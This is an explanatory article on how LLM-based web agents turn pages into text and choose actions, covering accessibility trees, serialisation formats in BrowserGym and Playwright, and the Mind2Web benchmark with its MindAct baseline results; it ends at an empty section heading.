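# How web agents built on large language models read pages and act on them

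## What is a web agent, and what does a web page look like to a program?

A web agent is a program in which a large language model operates websites for a user. The user writes a request, such as "find a hotel in Paris for three people", and the program opens a browser, reads the page, and clicks and types to carry it out. Browser Use and Skyvern are two open-source examples, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer models that can operate a browser.

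Programs that operate websites are much older than language models. A conventional automation script follows a fixed list of steps (open this address, click the element with this id) and fails when the site's owner moves things around. In a web agent, a language model instead chooses each action after reading the current page, so a user can send the agent to a site its developers never tried.

### The loop

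The model controls the browser only through a harness, ordinary code that builds the model's input and carries out its output. At each step, the harness collects an observation, which is a description of the current page, and passes it to the model along with the user's request and a record of earlier steps. The model replies with one action from a fixed list (the action space), such as clicking an element, typing into a field or scrolling. The harness performs that action in the browser and collects a new observation, whether or not the page has changed. This repeats until the model issues an action that means "done" or the harness reaches its step limit. The full record of observations and actions is called the trajectory.

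Tan, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree*, write the loop in symbols. The agent starts with an instruction $q$ in ordinary language. At step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$ and holds a history, $h_{t-1}$, which lists every earlier observation together with the action the agent took in reply. Each action is a triple, $a_t = (\mathrm{op}_t, \mathrm{target}_t, \mathrm{arg}_t)$: an operation, the element it applies to, and an optional argument. Typing a city into a search form is (TYPE, city box, "Paris"). Pressing a button is (CLICK, Search button), with the third slot empty. Their paper adds a memory of past tasks to this, but without that addition the model's whole job is to compute

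$$a_t = \pi(q, h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where $\pi$, the policy, is the language model together with its prompt. The website enters the formula only through the observations, the current one and those in the history.

The page description that the model reads leaves a lot out. The hotel's server stores the number of rooms left, and another customer may take the last one between two of the agent's steps. The browser holds cookies that keep the user logged in. Many agents use Playwright, a Microsoft library for controlling browsers, which handles cookies through separate commands, outside the page description.

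The model sees only part of even the page in the browser window. The page may contain menus that nobody has opened yet, or results that load when the user scrolls. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test site with several such traps to tell agents apart by their behaviour. On one page, a button appears only while the mouse rests on the panel around it. On another, a confirmation pops up between 1.5 and 3 seconds after a click. An agent that next observes the page after one second sees no sign that the click worked, and may well click again.

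### HTML, the DOM and the accessibility tree

A web page arrives as HTML, text in which tags mark elements such as headings, links and text boxes. The browser turns this into the DOM (document object model), a tree of objects that represent the page's elements, their attributes and their text. Scripts can add, remove and change elements for as long as the page is open, so within seconds the DOM may be very different from the HTML the server sent. The DOM is also large. WebAIM (2025), a web-accessibility organisation that scans the home pages of the top million sites every year, counted 1,257 elements on the average home page. The 2026 scan found 1,437, according to Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026).

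Rendering turns this tree into a picture. The browser combines the DOM with stylesheets, which set colours, sizes and positions, then works out where each element belongs and paints the pixels. A person sees the part that fits in the window, called the viewport.

The browser also derives a smaller tree from the DOM, called the accessibility tree, for screen readers and other assistive software. It gives each element a role (what kind of thing it is), a name (how to refer to it) and, where relevant, a state such as checked or expanded. MDN's *Accessibility tree* lists a fourth property, a longer description. Bay explains in *Full accessibility tree in Chrome DevTools* that the tree roughly follows the shape of the DOM but leaves out nodes with no meaning, such as a `div` (a generic container) that exists only for styling. In Bay's example, Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built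 on, turns a number field labelled "Age" and containing 42 into a node with the role `spinButton`, the name "Age" and the value "42".

The roles come from a table in W3C's *HTML Accessibility API Mappings*. A plain text input is a `textbox`, an ordinary dropdown is a `combobox`, and a `div` is `generic`, which amounts to no role. A stylesheet can also remove an element from the accessibility tree by setting it to `display: none`, though the element stays in the DOM. A page might do this with an error message that doesn't apply yet.

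An outside program gets access to all this through a control protocol. The Chrome DevTools Protocol is a set of commands that Chromium-based browsers accept from other software, and one of them, `getFullAXTree`, returns the entire accessibility tree. According to Chromium's published definition, each node can carry a role, a name, a value and the identifier of the DOM element behind it, so a harness that chooses "the text box named City" can find the element to click. Nodes that the browser hides from screen readers have a flag and a list of reasons, such as `notVisible`. The command is specific to Chromium. Mozilla declined to build it for Firefox in the bug tracker entry *Implement Accessibility.getFullAXTree*, and pointed to WebDriver BiDi, a protocol meant to work across browsers.

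Most agent developers use a higher-level library such as Playwright, which began as a tool for testing websites. A program can ask Playwright to click the button named "Submit", and the library handles the protocol messages. Playwright is also available as a server that gives a language model tools for opening addresses, clicking, typing and choosing from dropdowns. By default, most of these tools return a fresh copy of the accessibility tree after each action, according to Playwright's *Snapshots*, so the model can use the updated page to choose its next action.

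### A hotel-search form

A hotel site might have a search form with four controls: a text box for the city, a dropdown for the number of guests, a Search button, and a button with a crosshair icon that fills in the user's current location. The dropdown is the browser's own `select` element, but the Search button is a plain `div` that the stylesheet displays as a blue rectangle and a separate script file makes clickable. The crosshair also comes from the stylesheet, so its button contains no text.

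The left column below shows the HTML, and the right column shows the matching line of the accessibility tree. Each line in the right column uses the notation of Playwright's *Snapshot testing*, which gives the role, then the name in quotation marks, then any state in square brackets.

| HTML | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|
| `<div class="search-box">` | (no line) |
| `<label for="city">City</label>` | `text: City` |
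| `<input id="city" type="text">` | `textbox "City"` |
| `<label for="guests">Guests</label>` | `text: Guests` |
| `<select id="guests">` | `combobox "Guests":` |
| `<option>1 guest</option>` | `option "1 guest"` |
| `<option selected>2 guests</option>` | `option "2 guests" [selected]` |
| `<option>3 guests</option>` | `option "3 guests"` |
| `</select>` | |
| `<div class="btn" id="go">Search</div>` | `text: Search` |
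| `<button class="icon-locate"></button>` | `button` |
| `</div>` | |

The first half of the form comes through well. The wrapper around the form disappears, but nothing important is lost. The text box gets its name from the label whose `for` attribute points to it. The dropdown appears with all its options and a mark on the current one, which is more than a person can see before opening it.

The tree drops two things that matter. Search now appears as plain text, like the caption "City", with nothing to show that it can be clicked. The HTML is only a little better, because the class name `btn` is a hint but the code that reacts to a click is in the script file. *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's advice to site owners by Kulikowski and More, uses the same case, a `div` made into a button with CSS and JavaScript, to show what an agent misses when it relies on one kind of input. It recommends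 using a real `button` element, or at least adding `role="button"` to the `div`. With that attribute, the line would read `button "Search"`.

The icon button has the opposite problem. The tree identifies it as a button but doesn't show its purpose, because the crosshair appears only in the picture and the tree omits the class name `icon-locate`. The tree also omits colour, size and position, so a model that reads only the right-hand column cannot tell that Search is the large blue element at the end of the row.

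Both faults are common. WebAIM found at least one empty button on 29.6% of home pages in 2025, and Agiledrop reports 30.6% for 2026. In the 2025 scan, 34.2% of form inputs lacked a proper label. Chromium can take a name from other sources, such as the grey placeholder text inside a box, but if those are missing too, `textbox "City"` becomes `textbox`. Travel and shopping sites, where people would most like help with errands, are worse than average. WebAIM detected 51 accessibility errors on the typical home page, 59.7 on travel sites and 71.2 on shopping sites. These counts cover only home pages, and automated scans miss some faults, so they give only a rough idea of how often the tree will mislead an agent.

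Developers can repair the tree with ARIA, a set of attributes such as `role="button"` that add information missing from the HTML. If they use ARIA incorrectly, the tree will contain wrong information. In WebAIM's 2025 scan, home pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 on pages without it. Pages with ARIA also tend to be more complicated, which may explain much of the gap.

### From toy pages to the open web

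Researchers were training programs to operate web pages several years before ChatGPT. In 2017 Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and three colleagues published World of Bits, a platform on which software agents received a page as both DOM and pixels and responded with mouse and keyboard actions. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for finishing the task. They managed some tasks but scored low compared with human users, according to *User-Like Bots for Cognitive Automation* (2023). The platform's collection of miniature pages, MiniWoB, remained in use, as did its 2018 extension, MiniWoB++. *OpenHands* (2024) puts the number of these pages at 125. *LifeMem* (2026) gives logging in, copying and pasting text, and booking a flight on a simplified form as examples of the tasks. Each task stays on one page, and the instructions spell out the steps. Later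 groups tried other ways of learning on these pages, including a curriculum of tasks and large-scale imitation of recorded behaviour, but real sites remained too difficult. Tan and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards and the amount of exploration needed. A program that clicks around a booking site at random will hardly ever complete a booking, so it gets few rewards to learn from.

Training on huge amounts of text had already taught language models what "check-in date" means and a fair amount about HTML. OpenAI's WebGPT, an early example, searched and navigated the web to answer questions. *WebShop* (2022) introduced a shopping task that runs over several pages and needs backtracking, with "search" and "choose" as actions instead of raw mouse clicks. Researchers also tried language models on MiniWoB++, though many tested only a subset of the tasks, since some of the pages require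 vision. From 2023 onwards, research moved to arbitrary sites with Mind2Web, a set of human demonstrations recorded on real sites such as Airbnb and Twitter, and WebArena, whose 812 tasks run on working websites that researchers host themselves. The first general-purpose agents of this period included MindAct, which picks its target from the page's HTML, and SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

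### Structure, screenshots, or both

Web agents still divide along the same line as MindAct and SeeAct. An agent that reads a page's structure gets the page as text. Browser Use parses the HTML, while WebSurfer, the browsing component of Microsoft's AutoGen, relies on the accessibility tree. The agent in the ChatGPT Atlas browser, which OpenAI has since retired (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*), also used ARIA roles and labels, according to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ*. On the hotel form, an agent that reads structure has the three guest options from the start but has to guess about Search and the crosshair. Depending on how the harness builds the text, the agent may also get elements far below the viewport, or text in the DOM that no human visitor can see.

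An agent that works from screenshots receives the page as pixels and acts through the mouse and keyboard. Kang and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, Skyvern, and the computer-use versions of Claude and Gemini in this group. Such an agent can see the crosshair and recognize the blue rectangle as a button, but it can't see the guest options until it opens the dropdown, or a control further down the page until it scrolls. One of Kang and colleagues' test pages is a quiz whose answer buttons have HTML identifiers that contradict the text on the screen, so an agent's choice shows which of the two it relied on.

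Many agents are hybrids. In the usual arrangement, according to Kulikowski and More, the agent takes a clean list of interactive elements from the DOM and the accessibility tree, then checks it against a screenshot for layout and grouping. Kang and colleagues classify each hybrid by the input it mainly relies on. An agent's mix of inputs can vary from page to page. Playwright's server uses the accessibility tree by default, and its documentation recommends adding a screenshot for charts, image-heavy layouts and canvas apps, where a script draws directly onto a blank area and most of the content is not represented as elements.

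## How is a page turned into text that a model can read?

The accessibility tree is a structure in the browser's memory, but a language model reads tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of one. The harness therefore serialises the tree, or writes it out as text, at every step of the task.

The simplest option is to give the model the page's HTML, but many real pages are too long for that. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) is a set of test tasks on ServiceNow, software that large companies use for IT requests and office paperwork. Its pages came to between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens of HTML, even after scripts, styles and empty elements were removed. GPT-4o, which had the largest input limit of the models tested, could take in 128,000 tokens at once, so the researchers gave their agents the accessibility tree instead.

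### From tree to text in BrowserGym

BrowserGym, which the same group released with WorkArena, is a Python library that runs web agents in Chromium. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse et al., 2024) describes the data the library collects, and *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) summarises how that data becomes text.

BrowserGym first gives each element in the DOM a unique `bid` (BrowserGym ID) attribute. It then uses the DevTools Protocol to request the accessibility tree, whose nodes carry the same identifiers. If the model later replies `click('14')`, the harness clicks the element whose `bid` is 14. BrowserGym also records each element's bounding box (the rectangle it occupies) and a visibility ratio between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the element is inside the viewport.

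The tree for the hotel form now looks roughly like this. The numbers are invented, and the example omits a few intermediate nodes that Chromium adds.

```
generic (12)
    StaticText 'City'
    textbox 'City' (14)
    StaticText 'Guests'
    combobox 'Guests' (16), value '2 guests'
        option '1 guest' (17)
        option '2 guests' (18), selected
        option '3 guests' (19)
    generic (20)
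        StaticText 'Search'
    button '' (21)
```

`StaticText` is Chromium's role for a run of plain text. These nodes have no identifier, because a run of text is not an element in HTML.

Next, the harness drops nodes that seem to carry no information. According to Kwon and Lee, BrowserGym removes every node with the role `generic` or `none` that has no properties of its own. On the form, this harmlessly removes the outer wrapper (12), but it also removes node 20, the `div` that the site's designer styled as the Search button. The model can still read the word "Search", which remains as a separate text node, but it no longer has an identifier for clicking the button.

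The harness can also drop whatever is off the screen. *WebArena* (2023) describes an option to limit the page description to the viewport, and AgentLab, the toolkit for building agents on BrowserGym, has a similar setting. Another AgentLab setting keeps only elements that have an identifier, since the model can't refer to the others by number. The visibility filter can remove information the model needs. The options of a closed dropdown are not on the screen, so on the hotel form this filter would remove all three guest options, and the model could no longer see them without opening the dropdown, as a human visitor must.

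An agent can also keep every element and add the word `visible` to those on the screen, instead of removing the rest. The evidence mildly favours this approach. Drouin and colleagues searched combinations of settings for three models, and the best configuration for each used the tag and kept the off-screen elements. Filtering out off-screen elements lowered GPT-3.5's success rate on WorkArena from 8.5% to 5.8%, and removing the tag lowered Llama 3's from 20.0% to 15.8%. The standard errors were between 1 and 2.5 percentage points, so neither result is strong evidence on its own, and both models are now old.

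The text can also contain duplicates. If the hotel's developers replaced their `div` with a real `button`, Chromium would list a button named "Search" and, beneath it, a text node that also contains "Search". *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) gives an exact rule for removing such repeats. The code deletes a `StaticText` node if its parent's name already contains the same text, word for word, unless the parent is an element such as a paragraph, heading or article, where the text node holds the actual prose. It also deletes empty text nodes and leaves everything else alone. This rule changes nothing on the form as it stands. The caption "City" repeats the name of the text box, but the two are neighbours, and the rule only compares a parent with its child.

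Hajimiri and colleagues tested this rule, which takes little compute, on four WebArena sites using Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of ten steps. It cut the tokens used per task by between 6% and 17%. Success rates changed by less than three percentage points, rising on three sites and falling slightly on the fourth.

Finally, the harness writes one line per node, indented to show the nesting, in the form `[id] role name value`, followed by any states or tags:

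```
StaticText 'City'
[14] textbox 'City', visible
StaticText 'Guests'
[16] combobox 'Guests' value='2 guests', visible
    [17] option '1 guest'
    [18] option '2 guests', selected
    [19] option '3 guests'
StaticText 'Search'
[21] button '', visible
```

The prompt that goes with this text explains the notation. In an example from Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, the model must refer to an element by the identifier at the start of its line and can interact only with elements that have the `visible` tag.

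Real pages are much longer than nine lines. On WebArena, Kwon and Lee measured an average of 6,100 to 7,200 tokens per step for agents built on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.2. Some trees exceed 100,000 tokens, according to Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, and the raw HTML of a page can exceed a million. When a prompt is too long, AgentLab can leave out some of the earlier steps or cut the page text from the bottom. On a page of search results, the link to more results is usually at the bottom. These fixed rules don't address the harder problem of choosing only the elements that matter for the task.

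### How long an identifier lasts

An identifier like `[14]` is only meaningful for the page that the harness has just read. Kwon and Lee match nodes between steps using either BrowserGym's `bid` or a number that Chromium assigns to each DOM node, and they treat both as stable while scripts change parts of a loaded page. Hajimiri and colleagues, however, warn that after the page reloads or updates, the same `bid` may point to a different element or to nothing.

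Changed identifiers rarely matter for an ordinary agent, which gets fresh text before each action, but they matter a great deal for an agent that saves its actions for later use. Hajimiri and colleagues studied Agent Skill Induction, a method in which a model turns a successful series of actions into a reusable Python function, often with the identifiers written into it. The method tests each new function before storing it. On WebArena's shopping site, the function failed immediately in a third of these tests with Gemini 3 Flash and in 72% with GPT-5.4-mini. Changed identifiers were a common cause.

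### Other ways to write the page

Cleaned HTML is the most literal of the alternatives and keeps class names such as `btn` and `icon-locate`, which BrowserGym's text leaves out. But HTML mostly shows the page's initial state. After the agent types "Paris" into the city box, the box's plain HTML is still `<input id="city" type="text">` unless the harness copies the typed text in. An agent that reads only this HTML could easily conclude that its typing had failed. The accessibility tree lists the box's current value.

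HTML is also wordy. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), an account of running a commercial browser agent for a year, gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)". The field takes more than 100 lines of HTML, mostly nested containers and styling hooks, but only two lines in an accessibility snapshot, one for the heading and one for the text box.

Vardanyan's two lines come from the kind of snapshot that Playwright's server and a similar server for Chrome DevTools produce. The format is close to BrowserGym's, and each element the model might need has a reference number. To fill in the field, the model calls a typing tool with the reference 39 and the text. The main difference is that BrowserGym provides the tree and researchers choose the filters, while Playwright's server returns finished text.

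Browser Use instead goes through the DOM and numbers the elements that a user could click or type into. The Search button might appear as `[3]<div Search/>`, although the punctuation has changed between versions. Because the harness works from the DOM, it can use information that the accessibility tree lacks, such as a click handler or a style that turns the mouse pointer into a hand, and this may let it identify the Search button. *WebCanvas* (2024) describes a similar list that starts from the accessibility tree, with entries such as `[1] input 'search'`. Its filter checks each element's tag, whether the element is visible and usable, and whether it contains text or an image.

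| Format | The city box | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned HTML | `<input id="city" type="text">` | class names, link addresses, nesting | typed text, position on the screen |
| BrowserGym tree | `[14] textbox 'City'` | roles, names, current values | class names, plain wrappers |
| Playwright snapshot | `textbox "City" [ref=e3]` | roles, names, states, references | class names, colour, layout |
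| Indexed list | `[1]<input City/>` | controls and their numbers | most of the nesting, controls that the filter misses |

*Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025) compared several formats on the same 52 page states, taken from 18 tasks on real websites. For each format, GPT-4o was asked to name the elements it should act on next. Raw HTML averaged 109% of the model's 128,000-token limit, and 42% of the pages didn't fit. Browser Use's numbered list with a screenshot took up about 3% of the limit, and GPT-4o answered correctly on 32 of the 52 pages using the list without the screenshot.

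Schiepanski and Piël also tested their own compressed HTML, which merges nested containers, drops less useful attributes and shortens long text, but keeps every control. It used 16.5% of the limit, or about 21,000 tokens, and GPT-4o got 38 pages right. When they removed the remaining nesting and turned the page into running text with the controls inline, the score fell to 24. That drop is too large to be chance and suggests that nesting helps a model work out which things belong together. The six-page gap between the compressed HTML and the much shorter list is weaker evidence, and the compressed HTML would use several times as many tokens per step.

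### Where the text gets the page wrong

All of these formats depend on what the site's developers put into the page. The crosshair button appears as `button ''` in BrowserGym's text, and no filter setting will improve it. Vardanyan found that even well-known form builders contain unlabelled buttons, including the ones that open date pickers. Many sites also use icon fonts, which display certain reserved character codes as pictures. A visitor sees a magnifying glass, but the text contains a meaningless character. Hajimiri and colleagues strip these characters before comparing texts, because otherwise two identical labels may fail to match.

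Kwon and Lee fill some of the gaps by adding an image or link's address from the DOM when it has no name. A link to `/hotels/paris/map` is then fairly easy to understand. They don't do this for buttons, so the crosshair button would still have no name.

A wrong name for a page element is worse than a missing one. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on normal websites and on deliberately altered copies, some of which had labels that no longer matched their input fields. They grouped these cases with decoy records and phishing emails, as tests of whether the agent picks the right target. On this group, six agents that read pages through Browser Use scored 14 to 35 percentage points lower on the altered copies than on the normal sites. People also scored 13 points lower on their first attempt.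 These figures cover the whole group, not only the mismatched labels.

Converting a page to text can also lose its visual grouping. Suppose the hotel site lists its results as cards, each with a name, a price and a Book button. The box around each card is often a plain `div`, which BrowserGym removes, so the cards become one long run of names, prices and buttons. If the button sits above the name in each card, the model may easily book the wrong hotel. Kwon and Lee preserve the cards by keeping a wrapper when at least two of its branches contain something visible. Text that belongs together can also end up far apart. Developers often attach tooltips at the end of the page to avoid layering bugs, so, as Vardanyan notes, a field's help text can appear far from the field with nothing to link the two.

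A script that collects a page's text can miss some of the content. For example, a hotel's payment page may load the card form in a frame, a separate page embedded in the first, from a payment company's site. For security, browsers stop scripts on one site from reading a frame that belongs to another, so a harness that uses an ordinary script can't read the card form. It has to fetch each frame separately through the DevTools Protocol and join the results. Shadow DOM, a feature that lets developers seal off a component's internal elements from the rest of the page, causes a similar problem because the usual command for exporting HTML skips those elements. ServiceNow uses both, nested several layers deep, and Drouin and colleagues built BrowserGym to handle them because earlier test environments did not.

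Canvas apps such as Google Sheets, Figma and Canva have no such fix, because most of what the user sees in them has no page element for the harness to number.

### Dialogs that block the page

A list of elements gives their order but doesn't show which ones cover others. If a pop-up covers half the page, the buttons underneath may still appear in the text, in the same format as the pop-up's own buttons. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show a mild case, in which an agent types a query into Google and tries to click "Google Search", but the menu of suggested searches has covered the button. The click fails, and the agent learns of the problem only because BrowserGym includes the error message in its next observation.

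Dialogs that require an answer are a more serious problem. If a developer opens the browser's own `dialog` element as a modal (a window that blocks the rest of the page), Chromium leaves the blocked content out of the accessibility tree, so the text is accurate. But many cookie and consent pop-ups are `div` elements placed on top of the page with a stylesheet, and the tree still includes the content behind them.

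*A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case on a flight-booking site, where a privacy dialog covered the booking form. Given the flattened tree, the agent didn't recognise that the dialog was in the way and kept trying to use the form behind it. Given a screenshot, it identified the dialog but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps. The paper's own format puts the dialog's elements under a separate heading, `MODAL`, above the rest of the page. With this format, the agent first tried to close the dialog, then set the required switches, confirmed and carried on with the booking.

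A11y-Compressor finds dialogs with two rules. It looks for words such as "cookie", and it compares the current text with the previous step's, treating new elements as a possible dialog if the screen is otherwise the same. The second rule could also flag a harmless menu of suggestions. The program then removes hidden and duplicate elements, shortens long paragraphs by keeping the parts that share words with the user's request, and groups what remains by region of the screen.

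They tested it on 358 tasks from *OSWorld*, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. Only 44 of these tasks take place in Chrome. The trees come from the operating system's accessibility interface, as *OSWorld* (2024) explains, so the results apply only partly to browser trees. The average input fell from 8,758 tokens to 1,910, or 22% of the original. The largest savings were in the spreadsheet program, where the input fell from 30,181 tokens to 3,438. In Chrome it fell from 5,538 to 1,741.

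With the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B and two attempts at each task, success rose from 15.6% to 20.7%, or about 18 more tasks. In Chrome, it rose from 8 to 11 of 44 tasks. Takeshita and colleagues also tested each part of the program separately. Removing redundant elements alone left success at 15.6%, the same as with the plain tree, and marking the dialogs alone lowered it to 13.4%. The consent dialog shows how the text can mislead an agent, but only the three parts together raised success.

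## What did Mind2Web test, and how did its baseline choose an element?

The model has to pick one element from hundreds, however the harness writes out the page. To study that choice in *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded people doing everyday tasks on 137 real websites and used the recordings to test a baseline agent called MindAct. Researchers were still using the dataset and its scores in 2026.

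Mind2Web contains 2,350 tasks. Each one states a goal, such as checking whether a Boston restaurant offers pickup at 5 pm on March 18, and leaves the steps to the agent. A task takes 7.3 actions on average. The average page has 1,135 elements, compared with 28 in MiniWoB++. WebAIM later found a similar number of elements on home pages.

### Recording the tasks

Deng and colleagues divided five broad areas (travel, shopping, service, entertainment and information) into 31 narrower domains and chose three to five popular US sites in each. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to propose tasks. For inspiration, each worker saw ten sample tasks that ChatGPT had written for the site. The researchers rejected proposals that were too similar to the samples.

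The workers then demonstrated their tasks in a browser with a recording tool. For each step, the worker clicked an element, and the tool highlighted it but blocked the click. The worker then chose an operation from a menu, and the tool carried it out. Each recorded step therefore consists of exactly one element and one operation. If a step would have affected other people, such as posting a comment, the worker marked it as a fake click, which the tool recorded but didn't perform. The tool also saved each page in several forms, including its HTML, a DOM snapshot with layout information, and the network traffic.

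The researchers reviewed all 2,411 demonstrations and threw out 61. Among the rest, they deleted unnecessary steps from 187 and reworded 390 task descriptions to match what the worker had done.

The recordings contain fewer interruptions than the real web. Workers practised each task before recording it, closing pop-ups and solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) so that these would not come up again. The reviewers also removed leftover steps such as closing an advertisement. An agent tested on Mind2Web will therefore rarely face anything like the privacy dialog that blocked the flight-booking form in the previous section.

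### Three test sets and four scores

Each action in Mind2Web pairs a target element with an operation, which can be Click (including hovering and pressing Enter), Type or Select Option. Type and Select Option also need a value. On the hotel form, choosing three guests would pair the guests dropdown with Select Option and the value "3 guests". At each step, the model receives the task description, the current page and the earlier actions, and must predict the next action.

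The dataset has a training set and three test sets, which differ in how unfamiliar they are to a model trained on the training set.

| Set | Tasks | What is new to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,009 | |
| Cross-Task | 252 | the task, on a site it has seen |
| Cross-Website | 177 | the site, in an area it has seen |
| Cross-Domain | 912 | the whole area (all Information and Service sites) |

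Element accuracy is the share of steps on which the model picks an acceptable element. Several elements can be acceptable, because clicking the text inside a button does the same thing as clicking the button. Deng and colleagues start from the recorded element and find the nearest clickable element at or above it in the DOM. They accept the clickable element and all its visible descendants that lie within its rectangle on the screen.

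Operation F1 measures how closely the predicted operation and value match the recorded ones, word by word. *SkillLens* (2026) spells out the calculation. At step $i$, let $r_i$ be the number of different words in the recorded operation, $p_i$ the number in the model's prediction, and $s_i$ the number that appear in both. Then

$$F_{1,i} = \frac{2 s_i}{r_i + p_i}$$

If the worker typed "Paris" and the model predicts "Paris France", the recorded set is {TYPE, Paris} and the predicted set is {TYPE, Paris, France}. The sets share two words, so the score is $2 \times 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8$.

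Step success requires both an acceptable element and an F1 of exactly 1. With $e_i = 1$ when the element is acceptable and 0 otherwise, the rate over $N$ steps is

$$\text{StepSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[F_{1,i} = 1]$$

The "Paris France" step would fail, although many hotel sites would accept it. This formula gives every step the same weight. Deng and colleagues average within each task and then across tasks, so a two-step task counts as much as a fourteen-step one. Step success rates from different papers may differ a little because of the averaging alone.

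A task counts as successful only if the model gets every step right, but the model doesn't carry out the task itself. At step five, for example, it receives the page the worker saw and the worker's first four actions, regardless of what it predicted earlier. An early mistake therefore doesn't affect later predictions, and the model has no chance to correct it.

### How MindAct chooses

Most pages were too long for the models of 2023 or too expensive to send whole, so MindAct splits the work between a small model and a larger one.

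The small model is DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and it scores one element at a time. Its input is the task description and the previous actions, followed by the element's tag, text, and main attributes, and the text of its parent and children. During training, the recorded target counts as a correct match and randomly chosen elements from the same page count as wrong ones. Before scoring, simple rules remove invisible elements and those with little meaning. This cuts the average page from 1,135 elements to 580 and, on the training data, keeps the target 94.7% of the time.

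The 50 highest-scoring elements go to the larger model, along with a shortened copy of the page that contains only the candidates and their neighbours. The larger model doesn't see all 50 at once. MindAct shuffles them into groups of five and turns each group into a multiple-choice question, with "None of the above" as an extra option. On the hotel site, one question might look like this (the elements are invented):

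```
A. None of the above
B. <select id=0 guests> <option> 1 guest </option> <option> 2
C. <a id=1> Gift cards </a>
D. <button id=2> Sign in </button>
E. <a id=3> Help </a>
F. <div id=4> Our most popular cities this summer
```

The model answers with a letter, an operation and, if needed, a value. In this example, that would be B, SELECT and "3 guests". If the model chooses elements from several groups, MindAct regroups them and prompts the model again, until one element remains or the model has rejected them all.

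Suppose the agent has typed "Paris" and should now set the number of guests. On an average page, the small model scores about 580 elements, which it can do in batches. The 50 highest-scoring elements form ten groups, and the larger model answers one question about each group. If seven of the answers are "None" and the other three are the guests dropdown, a date box and a "guest rating" filter, those three form a new group, and the larger model chooses between them in an eleventh question.

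If only one of the ten groups had produced a choice, MindAct would have stopped after ten calls. If all ten had, the ten chosen elements would have formed two groups, and a final question would have chosen between the two remaining, for $10 + 2 + 1 = 13$ calls. At 10 to 13 calls per step, an average task of 7.3 steps needs 73 to 95 calls to the larger model.

The random grouping has little effect on the result. Deng and colleagues ran the same models five times with different shuffles, and the standard deviation of step success was always below one percentage point.

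### Results in 2023

The small model's top 50 included an acceptable target on 88.9% of steps in the Cross-Task set, 85.3% in Cross-Website and 85.7% in Cross-Domain. When it leaves the target out, the larger model cannot get the step right. If these misses were independent, the top 50 would include the target at every step of a 7.3-step task only about 42% of the time ($0.889^{7.3} \approx 0.42$), so even a perfect larger model would fail more than half the Cross-Task tasks. Later element-selection methods try to reduce these misses.

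For the second stage, Deng and colleagues trained three sizes of Flan-T5, an open language model from Google, on the 1,009 training tasks. They also tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with three worked examples in the prompt instead of training. The table shows step success in per cent, with task success in brackets.

| System | Cross-Task | Cross-Website | Cross-Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Base, writing out the element itself | 17.5 (0.0) | 11.0 (0.0) | 11.9 (0.4) |
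| MindAct with Flan-T5 Base | 41.0 (4.0) | 29.5 (1.7) | 31.6 (1.6) |
| MindAct with Flan-T5 XL | 52.0 (5.2) | 38.9 (5.1) | 39.6 (2.9) |
| MindAct with GPT-3.5 | 17.4 (0.8) | 16.2 (0.6) | 18.6 (1.0) |
| MindAct with GPT-4 | 36.2 (2.0) | 30.1 (2.0) | 26.4 (2.0) |

The first two rows use the same language model, and multiple-choice questions more than doubled its step success. Using a larger Flan-T5 also helped. Performance fell sharply on websites the model had not seen, but fell no further in entirely new areas. Deng and colleagues concluded that the difficulty comes mainly from the variety of site designs, since searching, filtering and filling in forms work much the same way for flights as for restaurants.

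GPT-3.5 did badly partly because it kept answering "None" on the grounds that the task could not be finished on the current page. That was usually true, but the question was only about the next step. GPT-4 was tested on just 50 tasks per test set, so a task success of 2.0% means one task. It was also given 10 candidates instead of 50 to save money. On the same 50 Cross-Task tasks, Flan-T5 XL reached a step success of 47.9%, against 36.2% for GPT-4. On the Cross-Website tasks the gap was only about three points.

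Task success was very low throughout. The best result for any model was 7.1%, by the middle-sized Flan-T5 on the Cross-Task set.

### From single steps to whole tasks

A model that gets half its steps right will complete very few tasks if it needs all of them. If each step succeeded independently with probability 0.52, a task of 7.3 steps would succeed with probability

$$0.52^{7.3} \approx 0.008$$

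or a little under 1%. Flan-T5 XL actually completed 5.2% of the Cross-Task tasks.

One reason is that tasks vary in length, and the short ones are much easier to complete. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) used a later sample of 90 Mind2Web tasks, of which 37 had one to four actions, 35 had five to nine, and 18 had ten to eighteen. If these took 3, 7 and 14 steps respectively, a model with a 52% chance of success at each step would be expected to complete about 6% of the 90 tasks, nearly all of them short. The other reason is that steps are not independent. Some sites are easier for a given model, so its correct steps tend to fall in the same tasks.

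Task success can also be low because errors are spread across many tasks. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes a model trained on recordings of office workflows and then tested on Mind2Web. Its larger version got 51.2% of steps right on the Cross-Task set, almost the same as Flan-T5 XL, but completed none of the tasks. One cause was that it had learned from its training data to click on a box before typing into it, while the correct step in Mind2Web is to type straight away. This caused only occasional errors, but a single wrong step is enough to fail a task.

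### What offline scoring misses

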